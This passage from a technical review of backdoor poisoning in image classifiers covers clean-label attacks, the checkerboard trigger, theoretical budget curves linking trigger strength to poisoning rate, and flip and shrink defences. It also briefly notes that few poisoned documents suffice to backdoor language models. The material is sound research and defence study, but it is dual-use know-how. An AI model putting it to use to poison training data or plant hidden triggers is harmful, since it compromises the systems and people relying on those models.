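All of these experiments used false labels. With true labels, the trigger also has to compete with the real object in the image.

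The usual loss function shows how one-sided this competition can be. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, the loss is −log p, and the image pushes the score for that label upwards with a strength of:

1 − p

Suppose a partly trained model is training on a picture of a truck with a square added and the false label "bird". If it gives "bird" a probability of 0.01, the push towards that label is one minus the probability, or 0.99. If the picture shows a real bird, the model might already give the label a probability of 0.99, which leaves a push of 0.01. Each poisoned image then strengthens the link between the square and "bird" only about a hundredth as much. At the start of training, when the model can't yet recognise birds, the two pushes are about equal. When the poisoned images show real birds, a pattern that the model can learn early therefore has a much better chance of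 becoming a trigger than one it learns slowly.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, found that an ordinary trigger added to correctly labeled images works on CIFAR-10 only if the attacker poisons an extreme share of the target class, such as 70%. They attribute this to the habit of choosing triggers arbitrarily. An arbitrary trigger has nothing to do with the target class, so the model needs many examples to connect the two.

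Their own attack computes a pattern that moves images further into the target class. It computes this pattern from examples of that class and public images that suit the same general task but show other classes, such as other people's faces for a face recognition model. They poisoned 0.05% of the Tiny-ImageNet training data and reached an ASR of 85.8%, compared with 1.7% for earlier clean-label attacks. *FFCBA* (2025) follows a similar principle. Its triggers must be stronger than the natural features of the target class but also correlate with them, so that clean images of the class help the model learn the trigger.

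An attacker can also reduce competition from the image's own features without changing the pattern, as Turner and colleagues did by making the objects harder to recognise. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) instead selects images that are already hard. One of its tests added the same sine wave to 10% of the target class in CIFAR-10 and varied only which images were chosen. The ASR was higher when the chosen images were harder to learn than most of the class. So even with true labels, an attack can fail for reasons other than the pattern.

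### A pattern designed to stand out

*Checkerboard* provides the best evidence that the pattern matters. Its trigger lightens and darkens alternate pixels by 10 brightness steps (out of 255), like the squares of a chessboard. The attacker needs no training data or substitute model to design this pattern.

The idea is that neighbouring pixels in natural photographs usually have similar values, so a pattern that reverses at every pixel should stand out. Let gᵢ be the pattern's value at pixel i, between −1 and 1. Under a simple model of natural images, the part of the pattern's score that depends on its arrangement is:

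Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. A pair contributes at most 4, when one value is 1 and the other is −1. Every pair in a checkerboard contributes 4, and the researchers prove that only the checkerboard and its version with light and dark swapped achieve the highest score.

The attack added the trigger to 20 of the 5,000 images in the target class, or 0.04% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and left the labels unchanged. The attack success rate was 95.72%, whereas a clean model assigned the target label to 5.2% of triggered images. Averaged over all ten possible target classes, the success rate was 93.0%. With a single poisoned image, it was 74.4%.

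The researchers then changed only the pattern, keeping the 20 images and the limit of 10 brightness steps. In the table, the number of opposite neighbours follows from the layout of a 32 × 32 image, which has 1,984 neighbouring pairs:

| Pattern | Neighbouring pairs with opposite signs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 1,984 | 95.7% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 992 | 84.0% |
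| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 992 | 58.4% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 960 | 33.9% |
| Random arrangement of light and dark | about 992 | 4.2% |

Every pattern in this table changes every pixel by the same amount, except pixels too close to pure black or white, yet their ASRs range from 4.2% to 95.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost any consistent pattern will work, at least with true labels and so few images. A sixth pattern, noise with values anywhere between −1 and 1, reached only 0.6%, but it also changed the pixels less on average.

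Visibility, measured by the contrast between neighbouring pixels, correctly predicts which pattern has the highest attack success rate (ASR), but not how the others perform. The bottom four patterns have almost the same contrast score, yet their ASRs differ by up to 80 points. Even turning the stripes by 90 degrees changes the ASR by 26 points.

Regularity might explain part of the gap. Training usually shifts or flips the images at random, which leaves stripes and checkerboards looking much the same but moves every dot in a random arrangement. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* similarly suggests that its best trigger succeeded because it probably survives such changes more consistently. Neither study tested this directly.

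Two further patterns show that standing out statistically is not enough to make a trigger effective. The researchers measured how real CIFAR-10 images vary and searched for the pattern that stood out most from this variation. The resulting pattern had an ASR of 10.2% when it could differ between red, green and blue, and 93.5% when it had to be the same in all three. The network evidently learned variation in brightness much more readily than variation in colour. This may also be why the low-variance pattern did so badly in 2020, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

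These results expose a weakness in the visibility reply. If "visible to the model" just means "easy for the model to learn", the reply is true by definition and explains nothing. The reply needs a measure of visibility that researchers can calculate before training, and contrast between neighbours only partly works as one.

The reply does better when the budget grows. *Checkerboard* compares its trigger with earlier clean-label attacks, including COMBAT and GenBound, two attacks from 2024 that rely on heavy computation:

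| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR, 20 images | ASR, 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with adversarial noise | 0.6% | 23.1% |
| Sine wave | 0.4% | 92.5% |
| Pattern from Zeng and colleagues | 0.5% | 50.1% |
| COMBAT | 6.1% | 92.2% |
| GenBound | 10.2% | 93.1% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% | 100% |

With 20 images, all the attacks had the same limit on how much they could change a pixel. With 500, each earlier attack used its own published settings, and the checkerboard's limit rose to 16 steps, so the second column reflects differences in strength as well as in the number of images. Still, three of the earlier attacks went from nearly useless to above 90%. In this table, an attacker has several good options with 500 images but only one with 20.

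The same researchers designed the checkerboard and ran all the attacks with 20 images, so the comparison may understate how well the other patterns work. The pattern from Zeng and colleagues did far worse in this comparison than in their own test on Tiny-ImageNet, at a similar poisoning rate. The checkerboard's ASR also depends on the network. With 20 images, it was 98.8% in one convolutional network but 35.8% in a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

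### Patterns that favour or oppose the target label

Some patterns affect even a clean model's output. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) call a trigger positive if it moves a clean model's output towards the target label, negative if it moves the output away, and neutral if it does neither. They made positive and negative triggers by using a clean model to compute a faint change for each image, and used an ordinary patch as the neutral trigger.

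They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with each type, using false labels, and tested the triggers on both clean and backdoored models:

| Trigger | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 74.8% | 99.9% |
| Neutral patch | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| Negative | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the poisoned images had false labels, a patch that had no effect on the clean model became as effective as a trigger that had worked three times out of four even before poisoning. This supports the view that the choice of pattern hardly matters, provided that the pattern starts out neutral.

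In a harder version of the attack, which aims to send any image to any class, Huang and colleagues used a different patch for each class. When 1% of the images were poisoned and given false labels, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 94.7% for patches and 98.5% for positive triggers. When 10% were poisoned and kept their true labels, it fell to 10.8% for patches but only to 92.2% for positive triggers. Much of that gap probably doesn't come from poisoning, because positive triggers already fool a clean model most of the time.

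The negative trigger is the hardest case for the visibility reply. It clearly affects the model, since the researchers computed it to do so, and 500 poisoned images with false labels are normally plenty, yet the attack failed completely. The trigger was visible but contained evidence against the target label, and the same change could be a good trigger for some other label. The result applies only partly to fixed patterns, because Huang and colleagues computed a new negative change for every image, and the triggered images may also have had too little in common for the model to learn.

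## What makes a learned trigger strong

A useful measure of strength would predict, before training, whether a trigger will succeed, given the clean images, the trigger and the number of images the attacker can poison. It would predict both that a checkerboard succeeds with 20 images and that a random arrangement of the same light and dark pixels fails. Researchers have looked for such a measure mainly in models simple enough to solve exactly. In all their formulas, a trigger's size matters less than its size relative to the variation in natural images. The formulas give different answers for how many poisoned images a stronger trigger can replace, and they only partly describe how real networks behave.

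### How quickly a model takes up the backdoor

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measured how readily a model learns a trigger by adding the poisoned images gradually. They minimised this total, raising β from 0 to 1:

L(clean images) + β · L(poisoned images) + λ · Ω(θ)

The weight β sets how much the poisoned images count. Ω measures the size of the model's parameters, and λ sets the strength of regularisation, which keeps a model simple by penalising large parameters. For each β, the loss was recorded on triggered test images, with the attacker's label treated as correct. If this loss drops steeply near β = 0, the model learns the trigger even when the poisoned images have little weight.

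The curve was steeper with a larger share of poisoned images, a larger or more visible trigger, or a more complex model. Model complexity mattered even though it is not a property of the trigger. In tests on pairs of classes, simple classifiers with strong regularisation often stayed accurate on clean images but failed to learn the backdoor. Linear classifiers had to increase their weights to learn it, and strong regularisation prevented that. The same patch could therefore be strong or useless depending on the regularisation strength, λ, although larger and more visible triggers left fewer settings in which the attack failed.

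Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained networks on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, using a pattern spread across the whole image. The attack aimed to make the model mistake each class for the next one. They summarised each curve by its slope at the start, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

| Network | Poisoned share | Epochs | Slope | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
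| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 95.9% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 97.8% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 97.4% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 98.8% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 50 | 0.9987 | 97.2% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 98.9% | 95.1% |

The larger network was easier to backdoor in every comparison. The attack's success rate was about 30 points higher on it when 5% of the images were poisoned, and 6 points higher when 15% were. The slope predicts attack success poorly here. With ten epochs of training, ResNet-18 had the same slope at both poisoning rates, but the attack's success rate rose from 42% to 88%. The rescaling squeezes all steep slopes towards 1, so it hides most of the differences between deep networks.

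### Directions in which clean images are rare

Manoj and Blum linked backdoors to complexity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021). They defined a "memorization capacity" for families of models and showed that any family with nonzero capacity is vulnerable to some backdoor attack. Wang, Kundu and colleagues point out in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) that this result doesn't let an attacker predict how well a particular trigger will work. They derive bounds on the errors a poisoned model can make when the trigger adds the same change to every image. These bounds depend on the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the change, and the distribution of the clean images.

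For a change of a given size, the strongest trigger moves images in the direction in which clean images become rare fastest. A flexible model can give triggered images a different label when almost no clean images look like them, but this is harder when many do.

Suppose images follow a bell curve in every direction, with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A change of 5 in the first direction is half a standard deviation, and clean images are 88% as dense there as at the centre. In the second direction, the same change is five standard deviations, and clean images are about four millionths as dense. A trigger of the same size therefore overlaps with far fewer clean images in the second direction.

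Wang and colleagues prove that if clean images don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can succeed. For example, the corner of an MNIST image is always black, and a single bright pixel there worked almost perfectly for Gu and colleagues. The proof assumes that the poisoning rate stays fixed while the amount of training data grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a real network will respond to a change of one brightness step.

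If the data follow a bell curve with at least some variation in every direction, the trigger needs a minimum size, and the square of that minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of training images. Going from a thousand images to a million raises the minimum by about 41%. It rises with more data because Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's errors shrink as fast as a clean model's.

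Tests on images support the role of a trigger's magnitude more than that of its direction. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) of a corner patch rose from 87% to 99% when its pixel value rose from 15 to 30. The test of direction used 100 artificial points in two dimensions. The trigger worked best at right angles to the line between the two classes, but this was also the direction of lowest variance, so the test can't show which of the two properties made the trigger strong.

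### The budget curve

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) uses a budget curve to show how much stronger a trigger must be when fewer images carry it. The curve gives the smallest trigger strength α that reaches a chosen ASR at each poisoning rate π. The paper counts π only within the source class, the class whose images the attacker alters, so with two classes of equal size, a π of 1% is 0.5% of the training data.

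In the model, source-class images follow a bell curve with mean μ, and target-class images follow one with mean −μ. Both have covariance Σ, the matrix of how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. The attacker adds αv to some source images, where v is a pattern of length 1, and gives them the target label.

The derivation starts by rescaling the images so that they vary equally in every direction. After this step, the length of the trigger is αT, where

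T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here T is a number, not the trigger function T(x). If v is one of the main axes of the data and the images have a standard deviation of s along it, T is 1/s. A pattern along an axis with a standard deviation of 1 therefore has ten times the T of a pattern along an axis with a standard deviation of 10. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that T is large where the data vary little, although at one point they write that it is large where the data already vary.

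S is the distance from the source average to the midpoint between the classes, in the rescaled units. The clean accuracy is Φ(S), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The alignment ρ is the cosine of the angle between the trigger and the class signal μ, also after rescaling.

If ρ is zero, the trigger is unrelated to the class signal. The rescaled data look the same along every direction unrelated to that signal, so the model can't depend on which of these directions the attacker chose. The pattern affects the result only through T, and two patterns with the same T are exactly interchangeable before training, however different they look. Both sides of the dispute about patterns are therefore partly right, since appearance itself is irrelevant but T can differ enormously between patterns.

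The quantity (αT)² also corresponds to P/V in Yang and colleagues' linear formula, where P is the squared length of the pattern and V is the variance of ordinary images. *Checkerboard* in effect maximises the same quantity under an assumed model of natural images.

#### Linear models

For a linear classifier, poisoning works in two steps. The poisoned images tilt the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to π × αT, as long as the trigger isn't too strong. A triggered test image then moves a distance αT in that direction. Its score therefore changes in proportion to the product of the two:

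e = π(αT)²

When π is very small, the exact solution becomes:

ASR = Φ( −S + ((1 + 2S²) / S) × e / (e + 2) )

Take S = 1, which gives a clean accuracy of 84%. The formula simplifies to Φ(−1 + 3e/(e + 2)). With no poisoning, e is zero and the ASR is 16%, which is just the model's ordinary error rate. An ASR of 90% requires the expression in brackets to be 1.28, so e/(e + 2) must be 0.76 and e must be about 6.35. The required strength is then:

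αT = √(6.35 / π)

The attacker needs a trigger strength of about 25 when the fraction of poisoned images, π, is 1%, and 252 when it is 0.01%, so a hundredth of the poisoned images requires a trigger ten times as strong.

It may be possible to hide a trigger with a strength of 252. If natural images have a standard deviation of only 0.1 brightness steps along some pattern, the pattern needs a length of about 25 steps to reach that strength. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is less than half a step per value.

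#### Models that learn features

A linear classifier can't change its features, whereas a neural network learns them from the data. Seddik and Seddik represent this with one extra unit that squares its input:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

In this formula, β is the strength of the unit and u is the direction it responds to. Training on clean data leaves β at zero, but adding poisoned images makes it proportional to π(αT)². If u matches the trigger, a triggered image gives the unit an input of about αT, which the unit squares. The effect on the score is therefore proportional to π(αT)⁴ instead of π(αT)².

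The formula for the ASR keeps its form, with e/(e + 2) replaced by q/(q + 4), where q = π(αT)⁴. For S = 1 and an ASR of 90%, q must be about 12.7. The two kinds of model then need the following strengths:

| π, within the source class | αT, linear model | αT, with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 252 | 18.9 |

With feature learning, cutting the number of poisoned images a hundredfold requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. The formulas are exact only as π approaches zero, so the figure of 6.0 is somewhat too low.

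Feature learning makes the backdoor easier to plant but doesn't raise its maximum success rate. For S = 1 and a small π, the ASR can't exceed 97.7% in either kind of model, however strong the trigger is. The loss of clean accuracy is proportional to π², so it is negligible in both when π is small.

The analysis assumes that u matches the trigger perfectly. To check this, Seddik and Seddik also trained u in a case with S = 1.5 and π = 10%. The match was 95% of the maximum when αT was 4 and 64% when αT was 16. The resulting attack success rate was still within three percentage points of the best possible.

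Seddik and Seddik suggest that the flatter curve helps explain a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of its training set. The curve can explain this only partly, because if the number of poisoned examples stays constant while the dataset grows, the poisoned fraction π falls and the attacker still needs a slowly rising trigger strength.

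#### When the trigger resembles a class

If ρ isn't zero, T alone isn't enough to describe the pattern. A clean model then assigns the target label to triggered images with probability Φ(−S − αTρ). For S = 1 and αT = 2, this is 50% if the trigger points partly towards the target class (ρ = −0.5), 16% if it is neutral (ρ = 0), and 2% if it points partly away (ρ = 0.5).

This matches Huang and colleagues' distinction between positive, neutral and negative triggers. It also partly explains why their negative trigger failed, because poisoning had to overcome evidence for another class before it could have any effect. The explanation is incomplete because, under the model, a strong enough trigger eventually reaches the same maximum success at any alignment.

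#### The image experiments

Seddik and Seddik tested their formulas using three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8, pullovers and coats, and CIFAR-10's ships and birds. For each pair, they estimated the averages and the covariance, drew 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian distributions with those values, and poisoned a fraction π of the source class, from 1% to 36%. The required trigger strength scaled roughly as π^(−1/2) for the linear model and π^(−1/4) for the model with the squared unit, as predicted.

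This experiment confirms the algebra on realistic covariances, but it can't test whether bell curves describe images well enough, because its points were drawn from bell curves. The trigger was also always the direction of highest variance, which has the smallest T of any direction. The experiment can't show whether two real patterns with the same T are interchangeable.

They also trained a neural network in two ways, once with its features effectively frozen and once with features that could change. A weaker trigger was enough at every poisoning rate when the features could change. This agrees with the suspicion that frozen layers protected some of Abad and colleagues' networks against small patches.

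A separate comparison measured ASRs at fixed strengths. On MNIST, with π at 1% and α at 1, the ASR was 97% with feature learning and 15% without. But clean accuracy also differed, at 97% with feature learning and 85% without, although the two should be equal under the theory. The models evidently differed in more than their ability to detect the trigger, so the gap in ASR overstates the advantage that the theory describes.

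### Why a stronger training trigger can fail

The budget curve assumes that the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time, but an attacker may not be able to match the two. A sticker on a real stop sign can't be too conspicuous, while the stickers in the training images can be as bold as the attacker likes. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) therefore fixed the test trigger and varied only the training trigger.

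They too studied two classes that follow bell curves, but with linear models trained on limited data, where the number of pixels is comparable to the number of images. For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the class signal, the weight that the model learns to give the trigger is approximately:

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data, the pattern, the poisoning rate and the regularisation, but not on α. When α is small, the bottom of the fraction is close to B, so the weight grows with α. When α is large, Cα² dominates and the weight shrinks roughly as 1/α. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

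A(B − Cα²) / (B + Cα²)² = 0, so α² = B/C

The model learns a smaller weight for a very strong training trigger because the trigger makes the poisoned images too easy to fit. Suppose the trigger has to add 2 to an image's score for the model to fit the attacker's label. If the training trigger has strength 1, the model needs a weight of 2. If it has strength 10, a weight of 0.2 is enough, and further training changes the weight little. With a weight of 0.2, a test trigger of strength 1 adds only 0.2 to the score.

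Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak also exists for the logistic loss commonly used in classification. C grows with the poisoning rate, so under squared loss the peak occurs at a lower trigger strength when the attacker poisons more images. An attacker with many poisoned images should therefore use a weaker training trigger than one with few.

The ASR also depends on how much weight the model gives the real class signal:

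ASR = Φ( (α_test · h(α) − h_μ(α)) / σ )

Here α_test is the strength of the test trigger, h_μ is the model's alignment with the class signal, and σ is the spread of its scores. As α rises, so does h_μ, which makes triggered images harder to misclassify but also improves clean accuracy. Poisoned images with a faint trigger act like ordinary labelling errors and weaken what the model learns about the real classes. If the trigger is bold, the model can fit those images separately. In the patch experiment by Wang and colleagues, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 likewise rose from 90% to 93% with the stronger trigger.

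To see whether deep networks behave the same way, Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish CIFAR-10's airplanes from its cars. They poisoned 5% of the data with a 2 × 2-pixel patch in one corner and tried 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5, with 25 runs each. The test strength was always 0.5, which changes each value in the patch by about 37 brightness steps out of 255. As training strength increased, the ASR rose to a peak and then fell, while clean accuracy rose. The formula for h(α) therefore describes the shape of the curve even in a network far from linear.

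### Why the two results do not conflict

According to Seddik and Seddik, a stronger trigger makes an attack with a neutral trigger more successful, while Flynn and colleagues find that it can make one fail. The difference is in the test trigger. If it grows along with the training trigger, its effect on the score is:

α · h(α) = Aα² / (B + Cα²)

This never falls. It rises towards A/C and has the same form as the fraction e/(e + 2) in the budget curve. With the invented values A = 4, B = 1 and C = 4, the peak weight is at a training strength of 0.5:

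| Training strength α | Weight h(α) | Effect of a test trigger fixed at 0.5 | Effect of a test trigger of strength α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

Seddik and Seddik's linear model has the same peak. When π is small, the weight on the trigger is proportional to παT / (1 + π(αT)²/2), which is largest when αT = √(2/π), or about 14 for π = 1%. The attacker in the worked example needed a strength of 25, well past the peak, to reach an ASR of 90%. The attack succeeds only because the test trigger is equally strong.

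This also fits Barni and colleagues' success with waves that were stronger at test time than in training. Training with a moderate trigger produces a large weight, and a strong trigger at test time then increases that weight's effect on the output.

### A race between the trigger and the real features

The formulas so far describe a model at the end of training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) analyzes the training process in a small two-layer convolutional network. In its setup, each image contains one of K useful features, such as a wing or a beak, and some images from the non-target class also contain a trigger and have a false label.

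They describe learning as a race. With n training images, each feature appears in about n/K of them, and the trigger appears in m of them. When noise is absent, the network learns the trigger well before the features if:

(trigger length / feature length)³ is much larger than n / (mK)

If 1% of the images are poisoned and there are ten features, the right-hand side is 10, so the trigger has to be well over twice as long as a feature. With 100 features, it falls to 1, because each feature is then as rare as the trigger. A trigger is therefore easier to plant when the real content of a class is varied, and you can't tell this by examining the trigger alone.

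Again, the formula depends on the trigger's length and not its appearance, because Li and Liu assume that the trigger has nothing in common with the real features and that the noise is equal in every direction. But their trade-off differs from the budget curve. By the race formula, using a hundredth as many poisoned images requires a trigger about 4.6 times as long. Their main theorem sets a different condition for success, which would require a trigger ten times as long.

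### How well the formulas fit trained networks

Li and Liu's own experiments make it possible to compare these trade-offs with real training. They trained ResNet-18 on 6,000 images of CIFAR-10's airplanes and birds, using a corner patch at different opacities, and obtained these ASRs:

| Opacity of the patch | 1% poisoned | 2% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.3% | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 90.3% |
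| 50% | 12.3% | 14.9% | 56.5% | 96.4% | 99.7% |
| 75% | 19.4% | 44.8% | 96.2% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 41.1% | 90.4% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 100% |

The patch first passed 90% with 2% of the images poisoned at full opacity, and with 8% poisoned at a quarter of that opacity. An attacker with a quarter as many poisoned images therefore needed a trigger about four times as strong. The linear budget curve predicts a trigger twice as strong, the race formula 1.6 times, and the curve with feature learning 1.4 times. A second trigger, with a mark in each of the four corners, gave the same ratio, passing 90% with 1% of the images poisoned at full opacity and 4% at a quarter of that opacity.

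The ratio is rough because Li and Liu raised the poisoning rate in steps of one percentage point. It still suggests that the gentle trade-off in the feature-learning formula doesn't hold for ordinary networks trained on a few thousand images.

One likely reason is that the budget curve assumes unlimited data and so depends only on the share of poisoned images. In the experiments, their number also mattered. At a fixed rate of 1%, the ASR of the corner patch was 15.5% with 2,000 training images (20 poisoned), 41.1% with 6,000 (60 poisoned) and 98.7% with 10,000 (100 poisoned). When Li and Liu put 100 poisoned images into the smallest dataset, a rate of 5%, the ASR was 94.0%. So 100 poisoned images were enough for an ASR above 90% at either rate.

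The evidence about direction is also mixed. Flynn and colleagues prove that, under squared loss, the best trigger of a given length lies along the direction of lowest variance. They tested this on ResNet-18 with 20 directions of very different variance, one at a time, keeping the strength at 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack was most effective in the low-variance directions. This is the most direct support for the theory from a deep network, because only the direction changed.

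Other experiments had the opposite result. The low-variance pattern usually did worst in the 2020 comparison of four kinds of trigger, and the most statistically unusual colour pattern in *Checkerboard* mostly failed. Neither experiment reproduces the theory's conditions, since both used ten classes in at least some tests, and *Checkerboard* used true labels and only 20 poisoned images. But they point to a gap in the theory. Unlike a linear model, a convolutional network can't use every direction in the data equally well, so a pattern can be very unusual for natural images without being easy for the network's filters to detect.

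Regularisation creates another gap between T and the strength of a trigger. In the formula from Flynn and colleagues, the pattern enters through a slightly different quantity:

g = vᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹v

I is the identity matrix, λ is the strength of regularisation, and τ is a number that comes from solving the model. Along a main axis with variance s², g equals 1/(λ + τs²). If λ and τ are both 1, variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 give g values of 0.50, 0.99 and 1.00, and T² values of 1, 100 and 10,000. Regularisation therefore removes almost all of the difference between two patterns that lie in low-variance directions, even if their T differs tenfold. This agrees with the failures that Cinà and colleagues found in strongly regularised models.

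The strength αT fits some earlier results, such as the failure of black patches on black backgrounds and the higher scores of Yang and colleagues' larger patterns. The formula doesn't apply to a fixed warp, reflections, or noise that varies from image to image, because these change each image differently and so have no single v.

These analyses cover only two classes and mostly assume false labels. Natural photographs don't follow bell curves, and the solvable models are either linear or have very few trainable parts. The assumption of false labels matters most for the failures, because many of them involve true labels. Yang and colleagues' linear formula covers true labels, but the trigger's effect then also depends on the real content of the images, which no measure of the pattern alone can capture.

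## Whether the trigger shown later must match the one used in training

Training a model on a red square trigger does not teach it to respond to a yellow cross. Its response to a square that is fainter than the original or a few pixels out of place is harder to predict, because the training data usually contain no such images. Researchers have studied this by making small changes to the original trigger and by searching for entirely new ones.

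### Moving and dimming a patch

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a black-and-grey square, 3 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% when the square was in the same place in the test images, but fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. A quarter of the training images carried the square, so a shortage of examples did not cause the drop.

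The square's grey pixels had a value of 128 during training. Making them darker afterwards sharply reduced the attack success rate, but making them brighter, even up to 255, did not change it.

The result on position probably overstates how fragile most backdoors are. Li and colleagues cropped the training images at random before they added the square, so it covered the same pixels in every poisoned image. If an attacker can only supply data, the victim will normally crop the images after the square has been added, so each crop will move it slightly.

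Other changes had very little effect on ASR. Random noise cut one network's clean accuracy from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the ASR of a similar square stayed at 100%. Random shifts in hue, contrast, brightness or saturation never brought the ASR of any of three attacks below 92%. These changes don't move the trigger and barely alter its appearance, so the network could apparently still detect the square when it could no longer recognise most objects.

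### Why flipping stops some triggers and not others

Sensitivity to position suggests a very cheap defence, which is to mirror every image before classifying it. A mirrored ship is still a ship, but a square in the bottom right corner is now in the bottom left. Li and colleagues tested this, along with a second defence that shrinks the image by up to 4 pixels and places it at random on a black background. They also trained a second version of each backdoor, in which they flipped and shrank the poisoned images at random during training. These are the ASRs for a ResNet-34 network:

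| Trigger | Position in training | No defence | Flipped | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Fixed | 100% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Square | Varied | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Square at 20% opacity | Fixed | 100% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Square at 20% opacity | Varied | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Label-consistent | Fixed | 98.7% | 98.8% | 4.8% |
| Label-consistent | Varied | 96.4% | 97.3% | 98.7% |

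Flipping the image made both fixed squares useless and lowered clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. It had no effect on the label-consistent attack, the clean-label design by Turner and colleagues, because that trigger is symmetrical and flipping leaves its marks where they were in training. Shrinking the image does move the marks, and the ASR then fell to 4.8%, so the label-consistent backdoor was just as sensitive to position as the others.

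Varying the trigger during training removed this sensitivity almost completely. A network trained with the square always in one corner can reduce its loss with a rule that works only for that corner. If the square appears in many places, always with the target label, that rule fails on many poisoned images, so training favours a broader one.

The broader rule had limits. When Li and colleagues shrank the test images by more than the 4 pixels used in training, the ASR fell sharply. Varying the trigger also requires more poisoned images, because each version appears less often. In the other network, VGG-19, the varied label-consistent trigger had an ASR of only 86.0% without a defence, compared with 95.6% for the fixed one. The label-consistent attack used far fewer poisoned images than the other two attacks.

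In this test, Li and colleagues also shrank the clean training images. Otherwise, the black border left by shrinking would have appeared only on poisoned images, and the network could have learned the border as a new trigger.

Nguyen and Tran instead narrowed the trigger by giving images with slightly different warps their true labels. An attacker can thus make the same pattern a narrow or broad trigger by choosing which variants to include in the training data and how to label them.

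### Altered triggers in face recognition

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, made a wider range of changes to the trigger of an existing backdoored network that recognises the faces of 2,622 people. The trigger was a patterned square, added to each photograph at 70% opacity. They altered only the square, which had an ASR of 89% before any changes.

Most alterations weakened the attack steadily as they grew. Shrinking the square weakened it much more than enlarging the square did. Covering the square's upper left or inner part reduced the ASR far more than covering the same number of pixels elsewhere, so the network relied on some parts of the pattern much more than others. Increasing the contrast or opacity strengthened the attack, as did moving the square towards the centre of the picture. Brightening had not strengthened the attack for a square that was already at 100%.

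Pasquini and Böhme found no alteration invisible to a person that brought the ASR below 50%. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result for CIFAR-10, because three pixels are almost a tenth of the width of such a small image, and a person could easily see the difference.

They also asked eight volunteers to hold a printed copy of the square next to their faces. The printed squares succeeded about as often as digital ones in the same positions, although the network was generally less confident. The test was small, but it suggests that a physical copy of the square could also trigger this backdoor.

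Some of the attack's success did not come from recognising the trigger. In photographs where the face was too small to overlap the square's usual position, the backdoored network gave the target label to 32% of people even with no trigger present. A clean network never gave these faces that label, although it identified only 54% of them correctly. Poisoning had apparently redirected many of the network's ordinary mistakes to the target label.

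The same thing happened in a second backdoored network, which estimates age. Its ASR never fell below 40%, even when Pasquini and Böhme removed the trigger completely. An altered trigger with an ASR of 45% in that network would look moderately effective despite having almost no effect.

### Weak triggers in training and strong triggers in testing

Darkening a square trigger weakened the backdoor, but brightening it did not. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* that this asymmetry is common. They tested seven attacks in 13 configurations, including patches, blends, sine waves, warps, reduced colour depth, image compression and photo filters. For each one, they trained models at several trigger strengths and tested every model at every strength. Strength meant opacity, size, wave height or degree of distortion, depending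 on the attack.

These are some of the attack success rates (ASRs) for a white square trigger on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. A model without a backdoor would score about 10%.

| Opacity in training | Test at 20% | Test at 40% | Test at 60% | Test at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 25.9% |
| 30% | 89.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 11.1% | 91.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
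| 100% | 9.9% | 15.7% | 84.4% | 100% |

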